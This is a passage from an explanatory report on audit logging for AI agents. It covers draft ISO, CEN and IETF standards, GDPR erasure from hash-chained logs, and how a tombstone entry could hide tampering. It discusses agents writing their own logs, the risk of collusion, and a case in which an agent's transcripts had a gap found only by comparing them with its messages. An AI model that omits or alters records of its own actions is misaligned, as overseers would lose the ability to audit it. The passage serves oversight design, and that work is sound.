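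ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on last winter, does not require independent logging. Its "logging component" can be part of the AI system or an external service, and the draft allows but does not require log entries from outside observers. A vendor could therefore follow this part of the draft with either a log that the agent's harness writes about itself or one from a separate gateway.

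The draft is similarly flexible about tampering. An organisation must identify its own requirements for protecting the log's integrity and confidentiality, including any legal ones. For a recruitment agent this is close to circular, because the AI Act has no specific rule on tampering with logs. The draft recommends recording entries in a way that preserves their integrity over time, but in ISO's language a recommendation ("should") is weaker than a requirement ("shall").

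Some of the draft's requirements would still help an auditor. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, and specify how the system handles failures such as full log memory. An auditor could then find out whether the screening agent keeps rejecting people while its log is full. The draft also has a clause on third-party access.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the Act. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system worked, in enough detail for an authority or provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. The provider must choose a level of traceability according to the harm the system could cause. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. "Harm" includes interference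 with fundamental rights, so it could include a discriminatory job rejection. If the provider accepts that losing a job opportunity is irreversible, keeping logs for six months might not be enough.

The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than the usual cryptographic sense of an unaltered record. An unedited log would therefore lack integrity if it omitted the recruiter's confirmation. The draft also defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not happen, so a recruiter's failure to open any of the 30 applications is an event the system could log.

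These definitions set a high standard, but the draft is unlikely to specify in detail how to meet it. Its rules on implementation, including storage, retention, log protection and privacy, take up about a page at most, which is too short to explain how an outside witness or a separate recorder would work.

### Who writes the record in two Internet-Drafts

Engineers have also started to propose formats for agents' logs through the IETF. The most detailed is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), in which each entry records the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome and the previous entry's hash.

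The August version ranks agents from L0 to L4 by how well others can verify their identity, and uses the rank to set out who should write the log. At L0 and L1, an agent may write its own log but should declare that it does so. From L2 upwards, the draft recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log and sign the entries with its own key. It does not require this, so even an agent with a fully verified identity could still write its own log and conform to the draft.

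Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter records. This is reasonable if the component only has to be independent of the agent. But the draft does not require a different organisation to run the recorder, so the retailer could run both the agent and the gateway, and it would have an incentive to hide discriminatory rejections.

The draft is stricter about timing. For high-risk systems, the log must contain an entry before the agent changes anything outside itself, and another entry should record the result. Before the screening agent emailed a rejection, the log would need an entry showing that the agent was authorised to send it. The first version, from March, had no such rule, so a company could have written the authorisation afterwards.

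Kuehlewind and Birkholz, whose design has the user, agent and outside service each record their own actions, approach independence differently. In their May draft, an auditing service that is "logically distinct" from the agent collects and signs the records, but the agent's host process may also perform this role. They acknowledge that this creates a risk of collusion and propose either using a separate recorder or registering the records in a transparency log that an outside party can run. The log would reveal later changes, but only a separate recorder's records could contradict an entry that was false from the start.

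An auditing system can use the transparency log, hardware-style attestation, both or neither, so the architecture suits many purposes, from restaurant bookings to payments. But a company with no outside check on its logs could still describe them as following the architecture, so a customer would need to ask which options the company had chosen.

Neither draft is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months unless someone replaces it. The IETF's page for the March version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual document with no working group and no intended status. The words "Standards Track" at the top of the draft show the status Sharif hopes it will reach and don't mean the IETF has approved it. A working group's decision to adopt a draft shows that its members want to work on the subject, but the text can still change completely before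 the IETF approves it.

Sharif's draft is unreviewed, and its account of European law contains errors. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, although the postponement was already in force. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, when both are about logging. These errors don't make the log format unusable, but vendors shouldn't rely on the draft's compliance checklist.

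### Deleting an applicant from an append-only log

The entry for application 318 contains a score and a career gap, which are personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their data in certain circumstances, but an append-only log is meant to prevent erasure.

The conflict depends partly on when the applicant asks. If she asks in April 2028, the retailer can keep whatever the AI Act obliges it to keep, because the right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations. The exception does not cover extra data that the retailer chose to log, such as a full copy of her CV that serves none of Article 12's purposes. If she asks again after the required period ends, the retailer needs another reason to refuse, such as a pending legal claim. Even without a request, the GDPR does not allow it to keep personal data longer than necessary.

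Deleting the whole entry would break the hash chain. As in *aiAuthZ*, the retailer could instead delete the separately stored, encrypted content and keep its hash in the log. It would also have to destroy every key that could decrypt any remaining copy, including any batch key like the one in *Agent Flight Recorder*. An auditor could then see that an entry existed at that point and that the entries around it had not changed, but could not see what the agent decided or why.

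### What a leftover hash can reveal

A hash can still reveal a short piece of data. Suppose the previous fingerprint is 257 and the deleted entry contained only the applicant's score, 41. Under the toy formula from the three-entry chain, the entry's fingerprint is the remainder when 31 × 257 + 41 = 8,008 is divided by 997, which is 32. Someone who has both fingerprints can try every score from 0 to 100 and find that only 41 gives 32.

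SHA-256 would not prevent this. A hash cannot be reversed directly, but anyone who knows the rest of the entry can hash all 101 possible scores and look for a match. A date of birth is hardly safer, because a 60-year range contains only about 22,000 dates.

Adding a secret random number before hashing solves the problem. If the number is 600, the toy fingerprint becomes 632. Once the retailer has deleted both the number and the score, an outsider cannot tell whether the entry held 41 with 600, 40 with 601 or any other matching pair. A real system would use a random number of at least 128 bits, so that nobody could try every possible value. Encryption with a random key has a similar effect, but only if the log stores a hash of the encrypted content rather than of the original text.

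European data-protection guidance reflects this weakness. In *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory group of data-protection authorities, classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which makes people harder to identify but does not make the data anonymous. It warned that an attacker who knows the range of possible inputs can hash them all. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, generally treats hashes of personal data as personal data in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, and advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data-protection principles.

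Whether a hash is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. An outside accountant who holds only a checkpoint of the retailer's log is therefore in a safer position than the retailer, which may still have the applicant's name in its email system.

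Sharif's draft does not fully solve this problem. It allows a "content fingerprint", a hash of the complete original text, and recommends keeping it after erasure to prove that the content existed. The draft claims that this process removes all personal data from the record because nobody can reverse the hash, although elsewhere it tells companies to look for personal data in hashed form. It also does not require a random number in the text, so someone could still guess the text and check whether the hashes match. This might work for a short record of the agent's reasoning, but a long one would be practically impossible to guess.

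If the applicant had obtained a copy of her entry before the deletion, the content fingerprint would let her prove that the copy was genuine, but it would also let someone who guessed the entry's contents confirm the guess. Deleting the random number prevents both, unless she received the number along with her copy.

### Erasure as a cover for tampering

The same procedure could help a retailer hide evidence. In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" replaces an erased entry. It keeps the entry's identifier, time and position, gives a reason for the deletion, and stores the original entry's hash so that a verifier can accept the change and continue checking the chain.

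Suppose no applicant has requested erasure, but the retailer wants to remove the recruiter's batch of 30 rejections. It replaces that entry with a tombstone that cites the GDPR. The hash stored in the tombstone matches the next entry, so the chain looks the same as it would after a genuine request. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, but nobody can check it without the deleted text. The draft does not require a new signature from whoever carried out the erasure.

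Its verification steps also conflict with its rule on tombstones. The steps require a verifier to report tampering whenever an entry does not match the hash stored in the next entry, and no tombstone matches. A verifier that followed the steps literally would report tampering at every lawful erasure, but if it accepted every tombstone instead, it would miss the retailer's false one.

The retailer could make its erasures easier to check by recording each request separately, with a case number, the date and the person who approved it. An auditor could then match tombstones to requests, and a data-protection authority could contact a sample of the applicants. The retailer could also have an outside party countersign each tombstone before deleting the content. That party would have to see enough of the request to know it was real, so the retailer would have to share some personal data with one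 more organisation.

Logging less avoids part of the problem. Sharif's draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores only their hashes. But an auditor who has only the hash of application 318 cannot tell whether the agent penalised a career gap. For a screening agent, it would be better to keep each score and the reasons for it in a separate encrypted store for as long as the Act and possible claims require, and then delete them along with their keys.

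### Annual audits in Illinois

The EU's logging duties depend on how a company uses an AI system, while an Illinois law signed in July 2026 applies to large developers of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

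An auditor can be independent even when all the evidence comes from the company being audited. METR found the gap in OpenAI's first set of transcripts only by comparing them with the agents' messages. An annual auditor who received only a developer's own summaries could not make such a comparison.

An auditor could also check the developer's transcripts, monitoring alerts and log of changes to safety rules against each other, though the developer controls all three. Cloud companies' billing and access records could show whether the developer ran large workloads that its monitoring logs omit. Companies that the developer's agents contacted may also have logs, as Hugging Face did.

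Some of this evidence has to exist before the audit begins. For the 2028 audit, a developer would need to start sending its future auditor checkpoints of its monitoring logs in January. An auditor who first arrived in December could only check the version of the logs the developer had by then.
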